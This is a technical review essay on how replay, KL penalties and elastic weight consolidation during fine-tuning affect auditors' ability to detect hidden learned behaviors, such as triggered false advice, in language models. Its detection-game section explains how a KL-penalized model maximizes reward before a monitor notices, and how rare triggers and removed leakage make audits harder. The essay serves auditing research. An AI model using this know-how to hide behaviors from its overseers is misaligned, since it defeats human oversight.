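# How replay and KL penalties during fine-tuning affect the auditing of learned behaviors

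## The constraints on fine-tuning and what an audit measures

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, usually to give it a skill, a manner or some knowledge that it lacked. Developers usually want the rest of the model to stay the same, so they often keep it close to the original model, as it was before fine-tuning. They may use replay, which mixes ordinary text into the new training data, or a KL penalty, which grows as the model's answers drift from the original model's. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead penalizes changes to the weights, the numbers that make up the network, and applies larger penalties to the weights that mattered most before fine-tuning.

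These constraints are meant to protect a model's existing abilities, but they may also affect auditing. An auditor tries to find out what behavior a model has acquired, without hints from its makers or access to the training data. Keeping a model close to its original might change where a new behavior is located in the network and how easily an auditor can find it. Researchers have tested data mixing directly and KL penalties less extensively, and nobody appears to have trained a model with EWC and then audited it.

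In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained several chat models on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). The documents present bad baking tips as professional wisdom, including preheating the oven to 450°F, using butter straight from the freezer, adding a quarter cup of vanilla extract, and moving the finished cake directly from oven to freezer. For a second version, they added up to 80,000 unrelated passages from C4, a large collection of web text, to the same documents. Both versions learn the false tips, though the mixed one may learn them less firmly. An auditor can tell that the unmixed model was trained on baking by comparing its internal activity on random web text with the original model's. Adding enough web text to the training data mostly removes this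 trace.

The fading has several possible explanations. The behavior may have moved into a smaller part of the network, or it may now be limited more strictly to conversations about baking. It may also be exactly where it was before, while one particular tool has stopped working.

### Why developers constrain fine-tuning

The usual reason for constraining fine-tuning is forgetting. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, describes the standard situation, in which a network already has good weights for an old task and someone continues training it on a new task using only the new task's loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The network then typically does well on the new task and badly on the old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

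*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) explains that a network forgets its first task because training on a second task changes weights that the first depends on, and the second task's loss doesn't measure the damage. The paper also explains that a remedy should exist because a large network has many weight settings that perform equally well, so some good solution to the new task probably lies near the old solution. A constraint steers training toward such a nearby solution.

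### The constraints as formulas

Replay is a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L(\theta) = (1-w)\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + w\,L_{\text{old}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L_{\text{new}}$ is the average loss on the fine-tuning examples, $L_{\text{old}}$ is the average loss on the added text, and $w$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the added text. For a language model, the loss on a passage is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next. When the two kinds of data are shuffled together, their ratio determines $w$. If the examples are of similar length, a ratio of 1:0.1 (one tenth as much unrelated data as fine-tuning data) gives a $w of about 0.09$, a ratio of 1:1 gives one half, and 1:2 gives two thirds.

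In the cake experiment, Minder and colleagues added web text without removing any cake documents, so the 1:2 version trained for three times as many steps and was still trained on every false document. Mixing lowered the share of cake text in each batch but not the total amount. The added data varies between studies. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, mixed C4 into synthetic documents but general chat data into example conversations. Replay in its older sense meant recording the old task's data and training on it again. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered this impractical for long sequences of tasks because the store grows with every task. For language models, public text of roughly the right kind substitutes for that data.

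A KL penalty compares outputs. Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, write the usual objective for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|x),\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x))\big]$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|x),\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)) = \sum_{y} \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

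In these expressions, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for giving that response to that prompt. The model under training is $\pi$, and $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that it answers $x$ with $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the original model. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the training prompts and, for the reward, also over the model's responses. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly divergence is penalized. If $\beta$ is too small, the model gains reward but may change a great deal, while too large a value keeps it close to the reference model and may prevent it from learning the task. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates target answers, a developer can add the same term, $\beta$ times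 the average divergence, to the loss.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the original model answers 450°F to 1% of questions about oven temperature, and the fine-tuned model to 90%. If all other answers are grouped together, the divergence on such a question is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.99)$, or about 3.8. If these questions make up one prompt in a thousand and nothing else has changed, the average divergence is below 0.004. The average can therefore be small even when behavior on rare prompts has changed greatly.

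PPO-ptx combines a KL penalty with replay. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a family of instruction-following models built from GPT-3, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the objective, which training tries to maximize:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi}}\!\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\!\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

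The reward $r$ comes from a second model, which OpenAI trained on human rankings of answers. $D_{\pi}$ denotes prompts paired with the current model's own responses. The log ratio averaged over those responses is the KL divergence given above. The reference $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is GPT-3 after a first stage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the penalty keeps the model close to that intermediate stage rather than to the pretrained GPT-3. The last term is the average log-probability of text $x$ drawn from the pretraining data $D_{\text{pretrain}}$, weighted by $\gamma$. Maximizing it is the same as minimizing $L_{\text{old}}$ in the replay formula.

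The KL penalty was meant to stop the model from over-optimizing the reward model, and the pretraining term was meant to repair losses on public language benchmarks. Setting $\gamma$ to zero removes the pretraining term and leaves ordinary PPO (proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm) with a KL penalty. PPO-ptx uses both terms, so if a PPO-ptx model proves unusually hard or easy to audit, an auditor cannot tell from that result alone which term was responsible.

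EWC works on the weights themselves. Kirkpatrick and colleagues minimize

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,\big(\theta_i - \theta^{*}_{i}\big)^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is a single weight, $\theta^{*}_i$ is its value before the new training, $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and $F_i$ estimates how much that weight matters to the old task. They compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, stiffer for the important weights. If one weight has an $F_i$ a hundred times larger than another's, the same movement costs a hundred times as much, and for an equal cost the less important weight can move ten times as far.

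The importance $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. In the form that van de Ven gives,

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{old}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^*}(\cdot|x)}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y|x)}{\partial\theta_i}\bigg|_{\theta=\theta^*}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The value of $F$ for weight $i$ is the average squared slope of the log-probability of an output $y$ with respect to that weight, where the input $x$ comes from the old data $D_{\text{old}}$ and $y$ is sampled from the old model's distribution $p_{\theta^*}$. A weight whose small changes hardly alter the outputs gets a value near zero and can move freely. Implementations approximate $F$ in different ways. On one image benchmark, the approximation used in popular software libraries needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation did. Readers therefore can't tell much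 from a reported $\lambda$ about how tightly a model was constrained unless the paper also explains how $F$ was computed.

Replay limits the loss of performance on other text, a KL penalty limits the change in outputs on the training prompts, and EWC limits the movement of important weights. None of the formulas has a term for where in the network a new behavior should sit or how easy it should be for an auditor to detect, so any effect on audits is indirect.

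### Localized, context-bound and detectable

People often call a behavior hidden or narrow when they could mean any of three things.

A behavior is *localized* when it depends on few weights, layers or directions in the network's activations, and *distributed* when it draws on many parts of the network at once. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer passes on for every token, and a direction is a fixed pattern across those numbers. Fisher information is one way to measure this for whole tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the Fisher information matrices of two tasks and took a small overlap as a sign that the tasks relied on separate sets of weights.

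A behavior is *context-bound* when it appears on its trigger, the kind of input on which it is meant to appear, and nowhere else. Measuring this needs two rates. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, define the first as

$$r(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{trig}}}\big[\mathbb{1}\{M(x)\in Y(x)\}\big]$$

which is simply the fraction of trigger prompts $x$ on which the model $M$ gives an answer from the set $Y(x)$ that counts as the behavior. The second rate, $r_c$, is the same fraction on prompts without the trigger feature. One of their models leans toward diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, and their two sets of medical cases differ only in whether that feature is present. A context-bound behavior has a high $r$ and a low $r_c$. A high $r$ alone could mean that the model diagnoses everybody with arthritis.

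A behavior is *detectable* if a particular audit, with a particular level of access to the model, finds it. The term has no definite meaning unless the audit is specified.

Suppose a model recommends a 450°F oven only after the user types a certain password, and the whole effect runs through one direction in one layer. This behavior is localized and context-bound, and an auditor who can only chat with the model will almost certainly miss it. If a model instead flatters everyone, through small changes in every layer, the behavior is neither localized nor context-bound, and a few minutes of conversation will reveal it. In *AuditBench*, a collection of test models for auditors, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that plain prompting reliably uncovered flattery and self-promotion, even in models trained not to admit to them.

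The actual cake model gives bad advice about baking, but traces of its training also appear in its activations on random web text. Such effects on unrelated inputs are called leakage, and the amount of leakage can differ between a model's answers and its activations. Szablewski and colleagues trained models to mention submarines in military contexts, to favor Italian dishes in conversations about food, or to repeat the false baking facts. On unrelated prompts, these models showed the behavior 0.14 percent of the time on average, against 0.02 percent for models without the training, and an investigator who read samples of their output usually learned almost nothing. Tools that read activations still recovered the behavior from some of the models, though their success varied widely by training method. Low leakage in a model's answers is therefore weak evidence of low leakage in its activations.

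### Model organisms and behavior strength

Scoring an audit requires knowing the right answer, so researchers build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behavior, and check whether an auditor can discover it. The cake model is a model organism made with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains on documents that describe or presuppose the behavior. The main alternative trains on example conversations in which the model displays the behavior. Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 model organisms spanning 14 behaviors, and added training to stop them from confessing because many would otherwise describe their hidden behavior when asked.

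Model organisms are limited as evidence because training on a single subject may leave traces that ordinary development would not. Much of the research on data mixing began with this worry and aimed to build more realistic test models. Its findings about constraints in ordinary development were a by-product.

Comparing two training methods also requires equal behavior strength, the rate $r$ above. A model that gives the false advice twice as often may be easier to catch for that reason alone, regardless of how the constraint changed its internals. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted learning rates and amounts of data until nearly all versions of an organism were within six percentage points of a common reference. Organisms with equal behavior strength can still differ in how easy they are to detect. Wang and colleagues show two cake-baking organisms that both display the behavior about 71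 percent of the time, but one reading tool returns relevant words more often for one than for the other.

### What the auditor has access to

A black-box audit uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The auditor can converse with the model, write the opening words of its reply and let it continue (prefilling), have it generate the user's next message, or give it raw text to complete without the chat format. In a white-box audit, the auditor reads or alters the model's activations or weights.

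An auditor may also have the original model. Comparing it with the fine-tuned model, in activations, outputs or weights, is called model diffing. This helps because the two models share most of their internal computation, and subtraction removes what they share. Access to the original model is independent of access to internals, since an auditor can ask both models the same question without looking inside either.

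Minder and colleagues had an automated investigator, itself a language model, try to work out what another model had been fine-tuned for. With the results of activation diffing and up to five exchanges with the models, it identified at least the broad subject for 91 percent of 33 organisms. Without the diffing results, it did so for 39 percent, even with up to fifty exchanges and the original model's answers shown alongside the fine-tuned model's. The organisms' training included no unrelated data. On a subset of organisms, the investigator's grades did not differ significantly when the diffing used the pretrained model from which the chat model had come instead of the chat model itself.

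*AuditBench*, by contrast, got its best results from black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave their investigator white-box tools, which read the fine-tuned model without subtracting the original's activations. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 58 percent when an auxiliary model wrote varied texts for the target to complete. Two of the white-box tools, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, added little on any kind of model. The lack of a comparison with the original model may explain the difference between the two studies. But they also used different investigators and different behaviors, and the *AuditBench* models had been trained not to confess, so their figures cannot isolate the value of the original model.

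### The reading tools

Most white-box audits turn activations into something a person can read. The logit lens passes an activation from the middle of the network directly to the network's last step, which converts activations into next-token probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens hint at what the activation represents. A variant, the Jacobian lens, corrects for how representations change from layer to layer, which helps most in early layers.

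Patchscope pastes the activation into a separate prompt that repeats each item, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello", and records which token the model produces next. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model generates text, which exaggerates whatever the direction represents. When Minder and colleagues steered one cake model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing instructions for baking a cake.

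An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of active features, ideally ones a person can name.

Except for steering, which needs a direction from another source, these tools can be applied to one model's activations or to the difference between two models' activations. The activation difference lens (ADL), the diffing method behind the cake result, runs both models on 10,000 random texts and averages the difference in their middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions. It then interprets those averages with the logit lens, Patchscope and steering.

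## What theory says about closeness to the original model and detection

A KL penalty limits how far a fine-tuned model's outputs diverge from the original's, and that divergence determines how many answers an auditor must read to tell the two models apart. The theory predicts that a penalty on broad prompts will remove leakage much more readily than it removes a rare behavior, and it extends roughly to elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It covers only outputs, so an auditor cannot use it to determine how much the activations have changed.

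### The sequential detection game

Harris and colleagues analyze a game between an agent and a monitor. The monitor intends to run the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but the agent may have replaced it with a fine-tuned model $\pi$. At each step, a prompt $x$ arrives from a fixed distribution, the deployed model gives an answer $y$, and the monitor decides whether to stop. The agent collects a reward $r(x,y)$ for each answer until the monitor stops. The monitor tries to stop as early as possible, but if the deployed model is the reference, the probability of ever stopping must be at most $\alpha$. This limit covers the whole run, so the monitor can check after every answer without raising its false-alarm rate above $\alpha$.

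The game also requires the assumption that the reference model earns a negative reward on average and that some other model earns a positive one. Otherwise the agent could leave the reference model running forever and never risk detection.

If the monitor knows which model the agent would deploy, its best rule is the sequential probability ratio test. After each answer, the monitor divides the answer's probability under $\pi$ by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, multiplies all the ratios so far, and stops when the product reaches $1/\alpha$. In logarithms, the answers add up evidence toward a threshold of $\log(1/\alpha)$. When $\pi$ is the deployed model, each answer adds, on average, exactly the KL divergence between the two models. This gives the bound

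$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \;\ge\; \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|x),\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x))\big]}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of answers before the monitor stops. No test that keeps the same false-alarm limit and always catches $\pi$ eventually can have a lower average. The ratio test approaches the bound as $\alpha$ shrinks, though it usually overshoots the threshold slightly because evidence arrives one whole answer at a time.

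The agent's expected total is its average reward per answer times the expected number of answers. Against the best monitor, that comes to $\log(1/\alpha)$ times the ratio of average reward to average divergence. The agent cannot change $\alpha$, so it should maximize the ratio. Harris and colleagues prove that the model with the highest ratio also solves the ordinary KL-penalized objective, for one particular coefficient $\beta^*$. For any $\beta$, the best model under that objective gives each answer the probability

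$$\pi_\beta(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z}\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

where $Z$ takes whatever value makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. This is a tilted version of the reference model, in which better-rewarded answers gain probability and the rest lose it. The special value $\beta^*$ equals the highest achievable reward per unit of divergence, or per unit of statistical distinguishability. A developer who uses a KL penalty is therefore training, without intending it, the kind of model that a strategic agent would choose in order to earn as much as possible before detection.

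The formula also shows how strong a penalty has to be before it suppresses a behavior. Suppose the original model recommends a 450°F oven on 1 percent of questions about oven temperature, and training gives that answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. The best model gives that answer about 2.7 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and nearly 90 percent of the time with $\beta = 0.15$.

To find $\beta^*$, Harris and colleagues train a model at some trial $\beta$ and compute its average reward minus $\beta$ times its average divergence. The trial $\beta$ is too small if the result is positive and too large if it is negative, so they can halve the search interval and train again.

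### The experiments on story length

Both of the paper's experiments used a single prompt, "Once upon a time", and rewarded the model for the number of characters in its completion. Harris and colleagues subtracted the reference model's mean completion length plus a small margin $\rho$ from this reward to make the reference model's average reward negative. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, for 15 optimization steps per run, with 400 completions per step.

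Harris and colleagues first tested whether $\beta^*$ is a sensible penalty strength in ordinary training. Longer stories eventually become less coherent, so they plotted length against narrative and grammatical coherence, as scored by GPT-5-mini. They compared their search with a grid of $\beta$ values that needed the same number of training runs. The search settled near the bend of the trade-off curve, where further length starts to reduce coherence sharply, while the grid for Qwen3-8B mostly produced models nearer the extremes. They call this evidence preliminary.

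The second experiment was an audit of a model that the agent had trained for length and deployed, as a company that charges by the token could do for profit. The monitor knew the incentive but had no access to the agent's model, so it trained its own from the same reference with the same reward and used that as the suspected model in its ratio test. The table gives the average number of completions before the monitor stopped, with the false-alarm rate in parentheses, over 100 trials at $\alpha = 0.05$.

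| Model and margin | Test using the agent's actual model | Test using the monitor's own model | Test using a mixture of grid models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, $\rho=0.1$ | 1.00 (0%) | 1.08 (0%) | 1.02 (9%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, $\rho=0.01$ | 2.49 (4%) | 6.61 (6%) | 20.36 (20%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, $\rho=0.1$ | 1.89 (3%) | 5.31 (1%) | 9.47 (15%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, $\rho=0.2$ | 1.75 (4%) | 4.40 (3%) | 6.23 (9%) |

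The monitor's own model worked well, although on Llama detection took about two and a half to three times as long with it as with the agent's actual model. The two players' searches arrived at the same $\beta$, so the gap presumably comes from randomness in training. The mixture's false-alarm rates are odd, because a mixture of likelihood ratios should in theory also stay within the 5 percent limit. One possible cause is a mismatch between the probabilities used to generate text and those used to score it.

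On Llama, $\beta^*$ fell from about 0.093 to 0.084 to 0.060 as the margin rose, and detection with the agent's actual model became faster each time. The bound predicts this pattern, though three points are weak evidence. The changes to the model were also very large. By the bound, stopping after 2.49 completions at $\alpha = 0.05$ requires a divergence of at least 1.2 nats per completion (a nat is the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms). Because the experiment used only one prompt, every completion shows the behavior, so the experiment doesn't test behaviors that appear only on a rare trigger.

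### Rare triggers and leakage

The bound can still be applied to that case by hand. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the threshold is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. Suppose a model's hidden behavior appears on one prompt in 10,000 and diverges there by 5 nats, roughly what happens when an answer with a probability of 0.7 percent becomes nearly certain. Averaged over all prompts, the divergence is 0.0005 nats, so the monitor needs at least $4.6/0.0005$, or about 9,200 samples. In practice this means waiting for the trigger to come up once, since a single occurrence supplies enough evidence.

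If the training also leaks, shifting the answers to every prompt by a barely noticeable 0.01 nats, this leakage alone lowers the requirement to about 460 samples. The monitor never needs to see the trigger, because the slight evidence from each sample adds up.

In a penalty computed over the same broad mix of prompts, the leakage contributes twenty times as much to the average divergence as the behavior does, and it earns no reward. In the formula for the tilted model, if every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, the exponential and $Z$ cancel, so the best model matches the reference exactly on that prompt. This holds for any positive $\beta$, so even a weak penalty removes all the leakage at the optimum. On the trigger prompt, the best model's answer depends only on $r/\beta$, not on how rare the prompt is. With a moderate $\beta$, the behavior remains, and the model becomes about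 twenty times harder to detect by random sampling.

This describes an ideal optimum, where the model can change its answers to one prompt without affecting any other. Real networks use the same weights for many prompts, so removing leakage may weaken the behavior or require more training than a developer does. The few experiments that have trained model organisms with a KL penalty give some evidence of how closely real training matches the prediction.

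### What the auditor has to know

The 9,200 figure assumes a monitor who knows exactly how the suspected model would answer but cannot choose the prompts. An auditor who knew the trigger and could choose the prompts would need only one or two. An auditor who suspects the wrong behavior may never succeed. In an appendix, Harris and colleagues show that when a test targets the wrong model, the evidence gained per answer equals the deployed model's divergence from the original model minus its divergence from the suspected model. If a cake-baking model is closer to the original than to the flattering model the auditor suspects, the evidence will tend to suggest that the model is unchanged.

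Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, study an auditor who can choose the prompts but doesn't know which of $M$ possible triggers is active. Their lower bound is on the order of $M/k$ queries, where $k$ is the divergence that a single sample from the active trigger provides. The auditor has to spread the queries over all the candidates, so only about one query in $M$ tests the active one. With 10,000 candidates and $k = 5$ nats, their inequality requires about 1,800 queries, even if the false-alarm and miss rates are allowed to add up to one third. Choosing prompts is little better here than sampling them at random.

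However, their result that auditing is hard applies only when each query can expose just a few of the candidate behaviors. If every answer carries some information about many candidates, the auditor can narrow them down quickly, however many there are. Leakage can provide such information. For example, if a model leans slightly toward baking on every prompt, an auditor can identify the subject of its learned behavior without the trigger. A constraint that removes this lean brings the model closer to the case where auditing is hard.

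*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a related case, in which a trigger is almost absent from the evaluation prompts but common in deployment. Detection depends on how far the fine-tuned model diverges from the original on the auditor's prompts, so an evaluation that leaves out the trigger could miss a behavior that users encounter every day.

The bound applies to telling the fine-tuned model from the original, but an auditor usually knows already that the model was fine-tuned and needs to compare it with every model that acceptable training might have produced. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves that when the innocent explanation is a set of distributions, the difficulty of detection depends on the smallest divergence from any member of the set. If training on accurate recipes would leave the same faint lean toward baking, the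 leakage in the example is no evidence that the recipes were false, and the count of 460 samples no longer applies. An auditor can still use the lean to decide which subject to ask about, and finding that subject is often most of the work of an audit.

### Which prompts the penalty covers

The argument about leakage depends on penalizing divergence on unrelated prompts. In narrow fine-tuning, however, a KL penalty is easiest to compute on the fine-tuning examples themselves. For a model trained only on baking, that penalty would directly limit the new behavior but not changes on other topics.

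*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a penalty of this narrower kind for models that pick up a bias from text written by another, biased model. The method computes the divergence token by token on the biased model's completions, so any restraint on unrelated prompts would be a side effect. It keeps the penalty at a constant strength for the first epoch and then reduces it linearly to zero, to limit early drift while still letting the model learn its task.

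*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its own answers would change if the prompt were different. Because this training could alter the behavior the model was learning to explain, one variant added a KL penalty computed on WildChat, a collection of general conversations. Behavior on ordinary prompts stayed essentially the same. This supports the first half of the prediction, that a broad penalty can keep unrelated answers from changing during narrow training. The test did not involve a hidden behavior or an auditor.

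*TMS* (2026) proves that, for any score between 0 and 1, the change in a model's average score is at most the average of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ over the prompts. A divergence of 0.01 nats on every prompt limits the change to about 0.14. This bound holds only for the distribution of prompts on which the divergence was measured, so a small divergence on baking questions does not limit the change on legal questions.

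In practice, a model's divergence from the original on one set of prompts helps predict its divergence on others, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that divergence on the new task reliably predicted how much a model forgot elsewhere, whether the training used reinforcement learning or supervised examples. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relation, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. Some of its models diverged more but forgot less. A KL penalty on the fine-tuning prompts will probably reduce leakage somewhat, but a developer who wants to remove the leakage has good reason to compute the penalty on unrelated text.

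### EWC as an approximate KL penalty

EWC penalizes movement in the weights and never looks at outputs during the new training. For small movements, though, it comes close to a KL penalty on the old data. To see this, let $\theta^*$ be the original weights and $\Delta$ the change, and take the divergence of the new model from the old one:

$$D(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{old}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^*}(\cdot|x)}\big[\log p_{\theta^*}(y|x) - \log p_{\theta^*+\Delta}(y|x)\big]$$

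Expand the second logarithm in powers of $\Delta$. The constant terms cancel. The first-order term is the average slope of the log-probability, which is zero because probabilities always sum to one. The second-order term contains the average curvature of the log-probability, and this equals the Fisher information matrix $F$ with its sign reversed. What remains is

$$D(\Delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F\, \Delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\Delta_i^2$$

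The last step keeps only the diagonal of $F$. Multiplying by $\lambda$ gives exactly the EWC penalty. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) presented EWC this way in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, so EWC's $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$ in a KL penalty.

If the old data is broad text, EWC should then have the same tendency to suppress leakage and spare a rare behavior. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, work out what this means for the weights. They look for the small update that helps the new task most within a fixed budget of divergence on chosen reference prompts. When that budget and a separate limit on the update's size both bind, the answer is

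$$\Delta \;\propto\; -(F + cI)^{-1} g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the new task's loss, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $c$ is a positive constant set by the two limits. Along a direction to which the reference outputs are very sensitive, $F$ is large and the update shrinks. Directions that barely affect those outputs remain nearly free. A trigger that never occurs among the reference prompts can have such directions to itself. But if the new task needs the same directions as the reference outputs, which Jung and colleagues call entanglement, the model cannot learn the task well without some drift, and leakage is no longer cheap to remove.

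The approximation fails in several situations, most simply when the update is large. The error grows with the cube of the update's length, so doubling the update can multiply the error by eight. The direction of the divergence also begins to matter. EWC approximates the divergence averaged over the original model's answers, while the detection bound uses the divergence averaged over the fine-tuned model's answers. The two are nearly equal for small changes. But if an answer's probability rises from one in a billion to 90 percent, the divergence EWC approximates is about 2.3 nats, while the one in the detection bound is about 18.

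Dropping the off-diagonal entries causes a separate error. Suppose two weights affect the output only through their sum, and every entry of their $F$ is 1. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 doesn't change the output, but the EWC penalty is 1. Raising both by 1 gives a second-order divergence of 2, but the penalty is still 1.

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) shows that EWC also barely protects the weights responsible for confident correct predictions, because the gradients used to compute $F$ nearly vanish when a network gives the correct answer a probability close to one. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) traces the problem to common implementations that use only the recorded correct answer. With two possible answers and 99 percent confidence, the squared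 output gradient is 0.0001 under that shortcut and about 0.01 under the exact definition. Removing this weighting raised accuracy on one image benchmark by 2 percentage points. The effect may be milder in language models, which often spread probability across several possible next tokens, but it would still leave their most predictable outputs with the least protection.

### Close outputs and different internals

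Everything so far concerns outputs, but a white-box audit examines activations, which can change a lot while the outputs stay the same. For example, many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying all the weights and biases going into a ReLU layer by 10, and dividing the weights coming out of it by 10, makes the layer's activations ten times larger but leaves the next layer's input unchanged. The network's outputs are then also unchanged, so the KL divergence is zero on every prompt, even though a comparison of that layer's activations would show a large difference.

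EWC does penalize this rescaling, because it adds a penalty for each weight that moves, even when the changes cancel out. It therefore discourages some internal changes that a KL penalty does not. It is unknown whether this affects an audit.

Rescaling is a fairly harmless example because an auditor could correct for it. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result about a network's last internal representation, which is converted directly into token probabilities. If two models have identical outputs and their representations use all the available dimensions, the representations must match up to an invertible linear map, such as a rotation or a stretch. This need not hold when the outputs are only nearly identical. They construct pairs of models whose divergence shrinks toward zero while no linear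 map relates their representations. They do this by rearranging how the model treats tokens that have almost no probability, which hardly affects the divergence.

A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), examines whether ruling out tiny probabilities restores the guarantee. If every token has a probability of at least $\tau$, the squared distance between the two models' logits (the scores that become probabilities) is at most $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence, and close logits imply similar representations. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier exceeds 20 million. For the rare-trigger example, where the KL divergence is 0.0005 nats, the bound on squared distance is more than 10,000, which is too loose to be useful.

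In the same paper, Nielsen and colleagues found a practical consequence when they trained student networks to imitate a teacher, some by minimizing KL divergence and others by matching logits. On an image dataset, the students trained with KL reproduced the teacher's predictions but lost much of the structure that lets a linear probe detect human-recognizable attributes. The students trained on logits kept more of that structure.

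Fine-tuning is less likely than imitation to produce different internals, because the fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights and normally stays near them. The theorems show only that a small divergence in outputs doesn't guarantee similar internals. A KL penalty strong enough to hide a learned behavior from any realistic test on outputs could therefore still leave a readable trace in the activations. However, a large difference in activations can also come from changes that don't affect behavior.

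## What replay, PPO-ptx and weight penalties preserve

Most experiments on replay, KL penalties and EWC come from continual learning, the study of how a network can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Researchers usually measure forgetting as a drop in benchmark scores or a rise in the loss on pretraining text. None of the experiments below includes an auditor, so they are only indirect evidence about auditing. They are still relevant because forgetting appears on inputs unrelated to the new task, and auditors often search such inputs. The activation difference lens, for instance, runs on random web text.

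### EWC on digits and video games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on images of handwritten digits. They made each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in one fixed random order, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. With ordinary training, accuracy on the first task fell steeply once training on the second began. A penalty of equal strength on every weight reduced the forgetting, but constrained the weights too much for the network to learn the second task. With EWC, the network learned the second task well and kept the first. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title as the original paper, also found much less forgetting with EWC, though the network learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

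Kirkpatrick and colleagues then trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn. Human-level play earned one point per game, the maximum. The agent's total score stayed below one without EWC because it kept forgetting how to play the earlier games. With EWC, it learned to play several games, though it scored lower than ten networks each trained on a single game.

To find out why, they added random noise to the weights of an agent that had learned a single game. Noise that mostly spared the important weights did less damage than equal noise everywhere, so the importance estimates are informative. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to the estimates, did just as much damage as the noise that mostly spared important weights. EWC therefore leaves free some weights that affect old behavior. A new behavior that uses those weights could also appear in answers to old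 inputs, even under a strong penalty.

### The benchmark losses that PPO-ptx repaired

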